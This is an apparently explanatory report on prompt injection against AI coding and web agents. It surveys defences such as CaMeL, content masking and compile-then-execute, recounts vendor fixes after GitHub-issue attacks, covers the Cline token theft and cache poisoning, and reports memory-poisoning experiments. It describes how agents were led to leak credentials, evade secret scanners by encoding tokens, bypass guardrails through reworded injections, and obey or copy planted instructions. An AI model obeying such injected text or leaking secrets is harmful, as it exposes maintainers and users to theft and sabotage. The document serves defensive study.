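*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. A CaMeL-style program searches the inbox for Bob's message, has a model extract the listing and the dates, and makes the booking. Suppose an attacker has sent an email that appears to come from Bob. If it tells the agent to forward the whole inbox, the agent doesn't do so, because the program has no step that forwards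 mail and the model reading the email can't add one. But the attacker can use false information instead of an injected instruction. If the email recommends the attacker's own listing, the program runs as planned and spends the user's money on it.

Policies on data can stop some outcome manipulation. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% when CaMeL only separated the two models. Adding ordinary policies lowered the rate to 23.1%. No attacks succeeded when CaMeL also tracked the indirect influence of untrusted data, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define in real use.

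A policy can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted. A rule against acting on details from an email would prevent the genuine booking as well as the false one. Geambasu and colleagues suggest instead that the email program show a booking button beside recommendations that link to trusted sites, so that the user chooses which email to act on. If the model misclassifies an email, it will at worst display a misplaced button, although it may still extract the wrong dates from the right email.

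### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

Separation is harder for agents that use websites, because a single page mixes the site's own menus with strangers' comments, and the agent has to see the page to use it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hiding only the parts that strangers wrote.

The site's owner marks every region that can contain outside content, such as reviews, usernames and uploaded images. When the page loads, a script replaces each one with a numbered placeholder. The agent sees the rest of the page and works through its task one step at a time. If it needs information from a hidden region, it sends a quarantined model the placeholder's number, a question and the required answer type. The answer can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one option from a list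 that the agent supplies. The software discards the quarantined model's reasoning and passes the answer to the agent only if it fits the requested type.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this with three models on ten websites they had built, using 100 tasks, half of which required information from a masked region. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. They also tested 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a site for storing and discussing code. Agents gave up on four because they required free text, such as the name of the main contributor. When the quarantined model could return text with the user's approval, the agents performed as well as undefended ones.

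The security test used a strengthened version of WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on web agents, because the original attacks no longer worked on recent models. Against Claude Sonnet 4 on GitLab, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. The test covered only 12 attacker goals, so masking's design is a stronger reason for confidence than the 0% result.

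They also looked for outcome manipulation by assuming that an attacker could choose every answer the quarantined model gave. Most of the resulting attacks only wasted the agent's time, but two were security risks. In one, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a repository. The repository names are masked, so the agent asks the quarantined model about each in turn and acts on the first "yes". The attacker can use a false "yes" to make the agent invite the colleague to the wrong repository.

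### Writing the program before visiting the site

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent whose planning model never sees the live website. The researchers first hand-build a "trusted API" for each site. This API is a documented list of operations, such as searching for a product or posting a comment, with the inputs each one takes and the form of its result.

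When a user gives Baya a task, a coding model writes a Python program that uses these operations. The model works in a sandbox without network access and tests the program on made-up responses. A separate engine then runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the coding model receives an error message containing no website content, and can revise the program up to three times. Programs can also call another model to interpret text, for example to judge whether a review is favourable, though only 11 of 627 did. That model has no tools and can only return a value to the program.

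Baya completed 77.8% of 581 benchmark tasks across four sites and three models. An ordinary agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 92.9% of the GitLab tasks, compared with 75.3% for Untrusted Content Masking.

The benchmark suits Baya, however. Chow and colleagues excluded tasks with vague requests, and they cite an earlier analysis that found no task on the benchmark that requires the agent to follow instructions in untrusted content. Baya can't do such tasks, for example opening an inbox and doing whatever the boss's latest email asks. It also takes about five and a half minutes per task, compared with less than a minute and a half for the ordinary agent with the same operations. It costs about twice as much to run, not counting the work of building the operations for each site.

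In the security tests, none of the 84 WASP attacks influenced Baya with any of three models. Chow and colleagues compare this with rates of 16.2% and 25.5% for the two ordinary agents, but these rates count any attack that influenced the agent at any point. Attackers achieved their final goal in only one combination of ordinary agent, model and site, where the success rate was 5.6%. On GitLab, ordinary agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 also resisted every attack. These attacks were therefore too weak to show how much protection Baya adds. Baya's restrictions also led it to complete fewer legitimate tasks during the attacks. On a forum site, with the same model, it completed 61.1% of them, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary agent with the same operations.

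### Testing the security argument

Since the attack tests are weak evidence, the case for separation depends mainly on an argument with four premises:

- The operator has identified every untrusted region.
- Only typed values come back from those regions.
- Values of those types cannot carry instructions.
- The values cannot add actions.

If all four are true, an attacker can't hijack the agent's control flow even with complete control of the quarantined model.

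Identifying every untrusted region is difficult, for the same reasons that operators overlook content channels. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted regions of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, but leaving the region containing the attacks unmasked raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a warning in the prompt. They also had a model write the rules from each page's structure, with all text removed so that the model couldn't be injected. It missed no kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, but about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. An operator could instead mask everything that nobody has marked as trusted. Forgetting to mark a trusted region would then make the agent less useful but not less secure.

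Baya does not need to mark regions because its planning model receives no live pages. The model relies instead on the trusted API and its error messages. An error message that quoted a stranger's comment would expose the model to untrusted text, so Chow and colleagues forbid such messages.

When several agents work together, untrusted text can also get around the restriction on what comes back. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including an injected instruction from the database, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues then modified CaMeL so that agents send each other instructions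 and untrusted data separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and never with the modified version.

Whether a value can carry an instruction depends on its type. A yes or no carries one bit of information. Untrusted Content Masking limits a list to ten options and each region to five questions, so five choices from such lists together carry fewer than 17 bits, about as much as two typed characters. The agent also writes the options, so the attacker can only choose among them. A whole number from a wide range can carry more information, but the agent has no reason to read a number as a sentence.

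Free text has no such limit. Even a username, an issue title or a file name can hold a phrase that a model would read as an instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest strict formats for coding agents, such as limiting the names of functions in outside code to 30 characters. They say that an injection is unlikely to survive this, but they don't rule it out. When Untrusted Content Masking returns free text, its security depends on the user reading the text carefully and rejecting anything hostile.

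CaMeL and Baya guarantee that values can't add actions, because the program is complete before it reads anything untrusted. A value can still select a branch already in the program. If the rebuilt issue sorter closed every issue labelled "duplicate", a stranger could get their own issue closed, but couldn't make the sorter delete a repository. Untrusted Content Masking gives a weaker guarantee, because its agent chooses each step as it goes, so a false answer can change the next step.

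The operator therefore has to look for dangerous branches. Nikolaou and colleagues check a CaMeL program before it runs. They work out the possible paths through it and compare them with rules, such as one that forbids disconnecting a computer without approval. The check sometimes rejects a safe program. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language whose compiler rejects code that exceeds the agent's permissions. This limits what a hijacked agent can do but doesn't stop injected text from influencing it.

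### What an operator can switch on during an incident

An operator can add a label or a stricter instruction in minutes, but separation requires software that has to exist before the incident.

| Measure | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Label untrusted text or tighten the task instruction | Nothing |
| Filter incoming items | A filter, ideally one tried on the project's own issues |
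| Let a quarantined model choose from fixed labels | A list of labels and a tested script to apply them |
| CaMeL | An interpreter, policies, and a description of each tool's output |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Marks on every untrusted region, a masking script and a quarantined model |
| Compile-then-execute | A trusted API for each website, a sandbox and an execution engine |

Even a filter is risky to install in a hurry. If the maintainers have never run it on their own issues, they don't know how many honest reports it will withhold, and its published detection rate is weak evidence of how well it will work against the attacker they are facing.

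Geambasu and colleagues argue that a reliable workflow needs the usual stages of software engineering, including design, testing, simulated attacks and gradual release. Maintainers have no time for most of these during an incident. For a job as simple as labelling issues, they could probably write the restricted version in a few hours, but they would be releasing untested code while investigating an attack. They would do better to build it in advance as a fallback. They could check that it still works once a month and after any change to the project's labels. When they suspect an injection, they can switch from the full sorter to the restricted one, so new reports still get a label while they investigate.

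## What vendors changed after attacks through GitHub issues and comments

Most projects that let an agent read their issues installed one from a company such as Anthropic, Google or GitHub, and they rely on that company to fix its vulnerabilities. In 2026, researchers published four sets of attacks on these products, each starting with ordinary GitHub content such as an issue or a pull request. The companies mostly responded by restricting what the agent could use or where its output could go, and rarely by keeping strangers' text away from the model.

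### Comment and Control

The security researcher Aonan Guan called the first set of attacks Comment and Control, after "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. In these attacks, GitHub replaced the server, both delivering the instructions and receiving the stolen data. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three agents, two of which Guan tested with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan and Liu also worked on the paper by Fendley and colleagues, which uses the same name.

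Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic product that checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, put no limit on the agent's tools, and passed the job's credentials to every command the agent ran. When Guan put an instruction in a title, the agent published an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token in its review as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the run's log, which maintainers seldom read. The attack mainly threatens projects that have chosen to supply secrets to runs started by outsiders' pull requests.

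Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used to find the credentials and added security advice to the documentation, but told him that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Neither change kept the title out of the prompt. Guan calls blocking individual commands "whack-a-mole", because another command can read the same credentials. He recommends allowing an agent to use only a short list of tools.

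That is better, but his second target shows its limits. The Gemini CLI Action read an issue's title, body and comments, and the agent published the project's Gemini API key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337 and credited a group that included Fendley, Liu and Guan, so this is probably the Gemini flaw described earlier, which Google has fixed. The agent there already had a short list of approved commands. Fendley and colleagues found more generally that an approved command can have the same effect as a forbidden one.

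The third agent, GitHub Copilot Agent, works on an issue when somebody assigns it and then opens a pull request. Guan hid his instruction in a part of the issue that GitHub's web page doesn't display, so a maintainer would see only a harmless request and assign it. GitHub had added three protections outside the model, and all three failed:

- A filter removed credentials from the environment of the commands the agent ran. The programs that launched those commands kept their own copies, and the agent could read them.
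- A scanner searched each commit for text in the format of a GitHub token. The agent had encoded the tokens first, so the scanner found nothing.
- A firewall blocked most outside sites, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent does its work. The agent put four credentials in a pull request.

GitHub at first closed Guan's report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. He then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built the filter specifically to prevent this problem. GitHub reopened the report, paid him $500, called the exposure an architectural limitation, and said it was looking for ways to restrict it further. It did not announce a specific fix.

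Lyons reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (The Register, 2026) that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Organisations use CVE numbers to check whether they run an affected version, and security scanners can do this automatically. The omission is more serious for Actions than for most software because a project can pin an Action to one version, which blocks fixes as well as malicious updates. Guan told Lyons he knew for certain that some users had pinned a vulnerable version.

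The companies' replies to Guan suggest a possible reason for not issuing CVEs, but it is a poor reason to tell users nothing. A CVE normally identifies which version contains a flaw and which version removes it. If a product was never meant to resist injection, or the weakness lies in its basic design, upgrading will not remove the problem and the entry may give false reassurance. But Anthropic had rated its flaw critical and changed the software, and a maintainer with a pinned copy needed to know both. In an advisory, the companies could also have recommended cutting the agent's permissions, which would have helped users on any version.

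### An author check that trusted every GitHub App

Claude Code GitHub Actions is a more general Anthropic product that sorts issues, reviews changes and writes code. By default its token can change a project's code, so Anthropic lets only people with write access to the repository start it. Anthropic built in this containment by author from the start. The software checks only which account submitted the text, not whether the text is hostile.

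*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could pass the check. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, noticed that the check accepted any GitHub App, which is an account for a piece of software, whatever the App's permissions. A repository's administrators normally choose which Apps to install, but anyone can create an App, and an App can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An attacker could therefore create an App, use it to submit a hostile issue, and have the product treat the issue as coming from a trusted account.

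Anthropic had written a second check, which uses GitHub's records to confirm that the account belongs to a person. The product ran this check when someone mentioned Claude by name in a comment, but not when a workflow started Claude with a preset instruction. One such workflow sorted new issues in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. Its agent could find credentials on the runner and edit issues, so an injected instruction could make it copy the credentials into an issue for the attacker to read. The attacker could then exchange them for a token with write access to the code. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository that holds the product, and malicious code added there would have spread to every project that uses the product.

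RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Four days later, Anthropic extended the second check to workflows with preset instructions, so Apps could no longer start them by default. The fix did not protect projects that had turned off the author check.

Many workflows let outsiders trigger the agent because Anthropic's example of an issue-sorting workflow turned off the check that blocked them. A comment in the example said the workflow needed this setting to handle issues opened by outsiders. Anthropic's documentation warned that the setting was risky and suited only workflows with very limited permissions, such as labelling. RyotaK argues that even labelling gives an attacker too much. Permission to label issues also lets the agent edit or delete them, and the agent needs an Anthropic API key to run, which is worth stealing. Anthropic's product also posted a public summary of each run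 by default, so an agent that could not comment could still leak data through the summary.

An attacker could combine the issue sorter with a second, more powerful workflow that kept its author check. The attacker would use the sorter to steal a token that could edit issues. When a maintainer opened an issue asking Claude for help, the attacker would use the token to rewrite the issue before Claude fetched it. The second workflow's check would still pass because a maintainer had opened the issue, even though the attacker had written the text.

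RyotaK reported these problems on 17 January, and he and Anthropic went through several rounds of fixes and new bypasses between February and April. Anthropic made four further changes:

- The product stopped publishing run summaries by default.
- A wrapper around GitHub's command-line tool began to accept only an issue number when the agent views an issue. The agent could previously supply a web address, with a secret inside it.
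- The product removed credentials from the environment of the commands that Claude runs.
- Claude began to ignore issues and comments that somebody had edited after the run was due to start.

Only the last of these changes narrows the content channel. The third resembles the Copilot filter that Guan defeated, which also withheld credentials from the commands but left copies in the programs that launched them. The third change would have the same weakness unless Anthropic also put those copies out of the agent's reach.

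Even after the fixes, RyotaK recommends against letting outsiders start the agent. He had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Four days after he published, Microsoft (2026) described another weakness, in the Claude Code Action's file-reading tool, that might let an attacker steer the agent towards sensitive files on the runner.

Anthropic rated RyotaK's findings 7.8 for severity and paid him $4,800, but paid only $100 for Guan's flaw, which was rated 9.4. This is probably because RyotaK had shown a check failing, whereas Anthropic regarded Guan's attack as something the product had never claimed to stop. The difference matters little to maintainers, since both attacks gave a stranger the project's token.

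### What an author check can miss

An author check can let in hostile text without anyone fooling the model. It may wrongly trust an account, as it did with GitHub Apps, or correctly trust the account that started the agent when somebody else wrote the text. Anthropic's rule about edited issues and comments partly addresses the second problem. Fendley and colleagues point out that after a maintainer has started the agent, an attacker can also update the branch behind a pull request or change a file that the content refers to. Indirect triggering can also succeed without a late edit if a maintainer asks the agent to look into a stranger's issue.

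An agent that trusts input from certain accounts will also trust an attacker who has stolen one of them. In October 2026, The Hacker News reported a credential-theft campaign that had compromised the accounts of two high-profile open-source maintainers.

These gaps make an author check a weaker containment measure than it appears, but it is still one of the quickest to apply. A maintainer who has opened the agent to everyone can reverse that by changing one setting. They should then test the result from an outside account and from a newly created App, because the original check would have passed the first test but failed the second. They also have to cancel any run that started before the change.

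### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets operators describe an agent's job in ordinary English. In *GitLost*, Levi calls the flaw a critical vulnerability that let an outsider with no password or access to the organisation take data from private repositories by posting an issue in a public one.

The content channel was the issue's title and body. The agent began work when the issue was assigned to someone. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and reply in a public comment. Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), GitHub automation assigned the issue, and the agent then copied the README file of a private repository into a public comment. A README usually only introduces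 a project, but an agent with read access to the repository could have copied other files in the same way.

Starting the agent by assigning it an issue can serve as a rough author check if a maintainer chooses which issues to assign. Assigning issues automatically removes this protection, because nobody decides whether the agent should see a particular stranger's text.

Noma presented GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product, and its evidence was that GitHub's guardrails against this kind of request had failed. The agent refused the injected instruction on its own but obeyed after Noma reworded it slightly to seem like part of the existing task. An operator relying on that refusal would have had no warning that a slight rewording could get around it.

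Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) instead blames the customer's configuration. Noma ran the test on its own repositories, with a workflow that had unusually broad access. GitHub already advised customers to grant only the permissions a job needs, to limit the agent's access to secrets, and to send changes through separate jobs, which it calls safe outputs. The agent proposes a comment, for example, and another job with its own permissions posts it. GitHub had also designed the product on the assumption that agents "must consume untrusted inputs", according to its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost.

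The misconfiguration reading better explains why this attack reached private data. The organisation must have given the agent wider access than GitHub's automatic token allows. Without that access, the model could have followed the same instructions in the issue and still had nothing private to post. But GitHub also bears some responsibility, because an agent that answers questions about a company's software is more useful if it can read several repositories, and customers will keep granting this access. Safe outputs would not necessarily prevent the leak, because the workflow normally posted public replies. The posting job would have to detect that the reply contained private text.

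Noma told GitHub about the attack and published with its knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it. Customers therefore had to address it themselves. Noma advised them to narrow the agent's permissions, restrict what it can post publicly, and keep users' text separate from its instructions. Narrowing permissions is the most dependable option for an existing workflow. For example, a company could let the agent that answers public issues read only public repositories, and use a second agent, which takes requests only from employees, for the private ones.

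InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argues that a private repository was never a real security boundary and worked as one only while every reader was a human employee. This overstates the case, since GitHub still blocks outsiders from opening the repository directly, but it describes well what happens when an agent reads private files and answers strangers in the same run.

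### The Novee findings

In August, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged had stolen secrets from the vendors' own repositories, where the products ran in their default configurations. It would be hard to blame customers for these results, as some did with GitLost, because the vendors ran their own products the same way.

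The content channel was again a GitHub issue. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, a single malicious issue could lead the agents to run an attacker's code or disclose credentials, which the attacker could use against projects that depend on the compromised one. Witts traces all three attacks to the same kind of mistake in the code that decides what the agent should trust.

The vendors' responses differed more than the flaws did. Anthropic released several patches and, this time, assigned a CVE, CVE-2026-54316. Google's flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.0, and Google changed Gemini CLI's trust model in a way that was incompatible with existing set-ups. A breaking change is inconvenient, but unlike a quiet patch, it makes maintainers look at the new rules when their workflows stop working after an update. Maintainers who have pinned the old version notice nothing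 and remain exposed.

For Codex, part of the problem was a writable instruction file, to which the agent gives more authority than to the text of an issue. ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that users had to change their workflows because OpenAI did not update the product. eSecurity Planet credits all three vendors with mitigations. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI's mitigation was advice, which protects only the projects whose maintainers follow it.

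### Later changes at GitHub

GitHub moved Agentic Workflows out of public preview on 28 October 2026. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that every repository on github.com can now use it, on free and paid plans. More projects could therefore repeat the GitLost configuration.

In the released version, agents have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions make any changes. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover custom jobs the operator adds or workflows the operator gives direct write permission. These protections are also weaker against leaks than against sabotage. In GitLost the agent misused its permission to read, and a read-only agent with access to a private repository can still put what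 it finds into a proposed comment. The new budget controls address the billing attack.

GitHub also tightened the rules at npm, its registry of JavaScript packages. Developers can publish a package from a workflow through "trusted publishing", where the workflow proves its identity and receives a token. The Hacker News reports that npm now refuses these tokens when an issue comment started the workflow, as it already did for one of the riskier pull request triggers. An agent started by a stranger's comment can still obey the comment, but it can't use this route to publish a malicious version of the package. The rule depends on what started the run, so a hijacked agent could still leave something behind for a later release workflow to use, as happened at Cline.

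### What the fixes changed

The table sorts the changes whose workings the vendors or researchers have described by the part of the attack that each one affects.

| Part of the attack | Change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Content channel | Claude Code Action ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger | Hostile text that was there before |
| Author check | Claude Code Action refuses GitHub Apps by default | Workflows that operators open to everyone |
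| Tool or credential access | Claude Code Security Review blocks one command | Other commands that read the same credentials |
| Tool or credential access | Claude Code Action removes credentials from the environment of the agent's commands | Any copies elsewhere on the runner |
| Tool or credential access | Agentic Workflows defaults to read-only agents, with separate jobs for changes | Direct write permissions, custom jobs, and any private data the agent can read |
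| Tool or credential access | npm refuses publishing tokens to workflows started by comments | Every other credential in the job |
| Exit channel | Claude Code Action stops publishing run summaries by default | Comments and edits to issues |
| Exit channel | Claude Code Action accepts only an issue number when viewing an issue | Other permitted commands that can send data out |

Google's new trust model for Gemini CLI is the closest to the author check because it changes what the agent treats as trusted. GitHub announced no specific fix for Copilot Agent after Guan's report. In the GitLost and Codex cases, the vendors left customers to address the problem.

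Six of the eight changes restrict access or the routes by which data can leave. This is partly because researchers reported stolen credentials, and a vendor's simplest response is to block the route the credentials took. A more basic reason is that vendors sell these agents to read issues and pull requests. Anthropic can't block strangers' issues from its issue sorter for every customer without withdrawing the feature, but a single project can block them for an afternoon. Closing the channel is therefore mostly left to the operator, and the vendor can help by providing a setting that closes it quickly and works as described.

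Most of the changes are also narrow. Anthropic blocked one command and one form of web address, and in each case the agent kept other tools that might do the same job. Fendley and colleagues found the same weakness across the workflows they studied, including sandboxes that protected files but left the network open. They recommend controlling three things together: who can start the agent, which credentials and tools it has, and where its output can go. Vendors can improve the defaults for each of these, but they can't know that an issue sorter holds a token for every repository its owners have. After such a disclosure, maintainers have to check whether they have pinned an old version of the Action, whether strangers can start it, and whether the job still needs the token, which they can remove without waiting for a patch.

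## What closing a channel leaves in place

Once an operator closes a content channel, the agent reads nothing more that the attacker posts there. It is tempting to treat the incident as over at that point, but that is only safe if four things are true:

- No harmful action has already finished.
- No credential has left.
- No hostile content remains in storage that an agent or workflow will use later.
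- No other channel carries the attacker's text to the same agent.

The Cline incident of February 2026 is a good test of the claim because Cline closed the channel within half an hour once it acted, yet someone still published an altered version of its software eight days later.

### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to each new GitHub issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow also copied the issue's title into the prompt.

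Security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that this worked every time he tried it on a copy of the repository. He told Cline privately on 1 January and tried three more times over the next five weeks, but received no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its publishing credentials. It also removed the agent that reviewed pull requests, so an attacker could not switch from issues to pull requests, as they could in a project that blocked only issues.

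At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used one of Cline's npm tokens to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool. The only functional change was a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on the user's machine. About eight hours later, Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that users had downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, and quotes a researcher who considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious. Users were lucky, since whoever held the token could have made the script install any program.

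The corrected version did not undo the installations. Cline had to ask its users to check their version and remove OpenClaw themselves.

### How a build cache linked two workflows

The issue sorter had a GitHub token that let it read the code and edit issues, and the only other secret it could access directly was an Anthropic API key. The publishing tokens, including the one for npm, belonged to a separate workflow that released a test version every night. The two workflows shared a build cache, which stores files such as downloaded libraries so that later runs don't have to fetch them again.

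GitHub separates caches by branch, regardless of how much access each workflow has. Both of Cline's workflows ran on the main branch, so code in either one could read and write the same cache, even though the issue sorter didn't need it.

Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when a repository exceeds its storage limit, normally 10 GB. An attacker who could run code in the issue sorter could fill the cache until the legitimate entries were deleted, then save altered files in their place. That night, the release workflow would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

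The tokens for the test version could also publish full releases. Two of the stores where Cline publishes its code-editor extension tie a token to the publisher, so the same token works for everything that publisher releases. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package for both versions.

A list of content channels would not have included this cache, because no model read it. The release workflow did not contain an agent. An operator therefore also needs a list of the storage each agent can write to and the workflows that use that storage. GitHub's documentation for its code scanner describes cache poisoning as a way to move from low-privilege workflows to high-privilege ones.

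GitHub has since closed most of this route. In June 2026, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* that a workflow can no longer write to the main branch's cache if an outsider can trigger the event that starts it. The announcement gives comments and some pull request events as examples. It doesn't mention new issues, but they fit the rule because anyone can open one.

The change came six weeks after attackers used the same link without any agent. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes the 11 May attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. A workflow ran code from an outsider's pull request, and that code poisoned the cache. The release workflow then loaded the poisoned cache, and the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. GitHub's audit log has no documented event for creating a cache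 entry, and a poisoned entry looks like any other in the cache list. Operators who suspect a cache should therefore delete and rebuild it.

### Why the token still worked

On 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed token was still active.

Cline had a second chance to notice the problem on 10 February, when an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension stores. Khan forwarded the claim. The next day, Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid. The sender was right about npm, but the OpenVSX claim was probably false or out of date, because Cline says it had successfully replaced that token on 9 February.

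Cline's reply also cited an audit of every release from 21 December to 9 February, which had correctly found no unauthorised versions. But the audit could not show whether somebody had stolen a token and not yet used it. Trying the old token would have shown in seconds whether it still worked. Cline now requires its staff to verify a revocation by testing the credential itself or matching its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page.

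### What is confirmed about the attacker's route

Cline has confirmed the flaw in the issue sorter and the use of the npm token, but it says only that an attacker could have used the flaw to get the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that the actor "reportedly" used prompt injection and cache poisoning. The Hacker News presents that route as established.

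*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for it. Bargury used an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity and found that an unknown account had opened an issue in Cline's repository on 28 January with a hostile instruction in the title. The account's owner closed the issue about five minutes later. The wording resembled tests that Khan had run in early January on his copy of the repository, which was public at the time. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the account's owner stole the credentials and later published the altered package, probably as a demonstration.

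| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title could make the agent run code | Confirmed | Cline's account and Khan's tests on a copy |
| Someone posted such a title in Cline's repository | Well supported | Public archives searched by Bargury |
| Someone poisoned the shared cache | Inferred | Unusual failures that Khan found in nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February |
| The thief took the npm token from a nightly run | Inferred | It fits the steps before and after |
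| The token still worked after 9 February | Confirmed | Cline's account |
| Someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 | Confirmed | Cline's account |

The archives contain the account's posts but no record of what Cline's agent did in response. Khan considers the issue sorter the most obvious way in but says the actual route is unclear. The sorter is a plausible route because the strange failures began three days after the hostile issue.

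If the thief got the token by that route, they probably had it about a week before Cline closed the channel. If they got it some other way, the issue channel had nothing to do with the theft. Either way, Cline could have prevented the altered release by revoking the right token on 9 February, without first working out how the thief got it.

Cline still had to close the channel. If it had left the issue sorter and the cache as they were, an attacker could have stolen the replacement tokens too. An operator should revoke old credentials immediately, but should not give new ones to any workflow until it has closed the attacker's route to that workflow.

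### Instructions left in an agent's memory

A stolen token can remain after a channel is closed, and so can a hostile instruction in the files that an agent keeps between sessions. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with such an instruction once it is there.

They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer, containing guidance files, notes on the engineer's preferences and a small code library. They then planted three kinds of instruction, each in the file where it would look most natural:

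- In a guidance file that loads automatically, a rule that every new Python file must print the user's private key, supposedly for a licence audit.
- In the notes on coding preferences, a rule to install a version of a software library with known vulnerabilities.
- In a general behaviour file, a rule to recommend a particular credit card in any answer about money.

The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Each received an ordinary task, such as adding a search algorithm to the code library, and each combination ran ten times.

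In single sessions, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never wrote the code that printed the key, which would have been an obvious theft, while Haiku 4.5 wrote it in eight of ten trials. But Opus 4.7 installed the vulnerable library nine times and GPT-5.5 eight times, following an instruction that looked like a normal project rule.

Gadgil and colleagues then ran sequences of three sessions: a task that could trigger the planted instruction, an unrelated task, and another that could trigger it. At the end they checked whether the instruction was still in the agent's files. The table gives averages over the three kinds of instruction.

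| Model | Sessions in which the agent obeyed | Sequences after which the instruction remained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Opus 4.7 obeyed the instruction fairly rarely but almost always left it in place. In one case it identified the credit card rule as a probable injection, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it, even though the workspace's own rules required the agent to update its files without asking. This caution is reasonable when a user is there to answer. But in an automated workflow, nobody may see the question, and the next session may use a model that obeys the instruction.

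An instruction can also become more effective in later sessions, or be copied to another file. Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-printing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to code left from the first session, which made the same code look normal in the next. GPT-5.2 never installed the vulnerable library, but in one case it copied the instruction to do so into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace. An operator who cleaned only the original file would have missed the copy.

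These results apply only once the instruction is in memory. In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues could not reliably get an agent to overwrite its own memory files by showing it hostile outside content, although Unit 42 has demonstrated a similar attack on another system. Each kind of instruction was stored in a different file, so the differences in their results may come partly from how the agent loads those files.

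### Attacks that wait in storage

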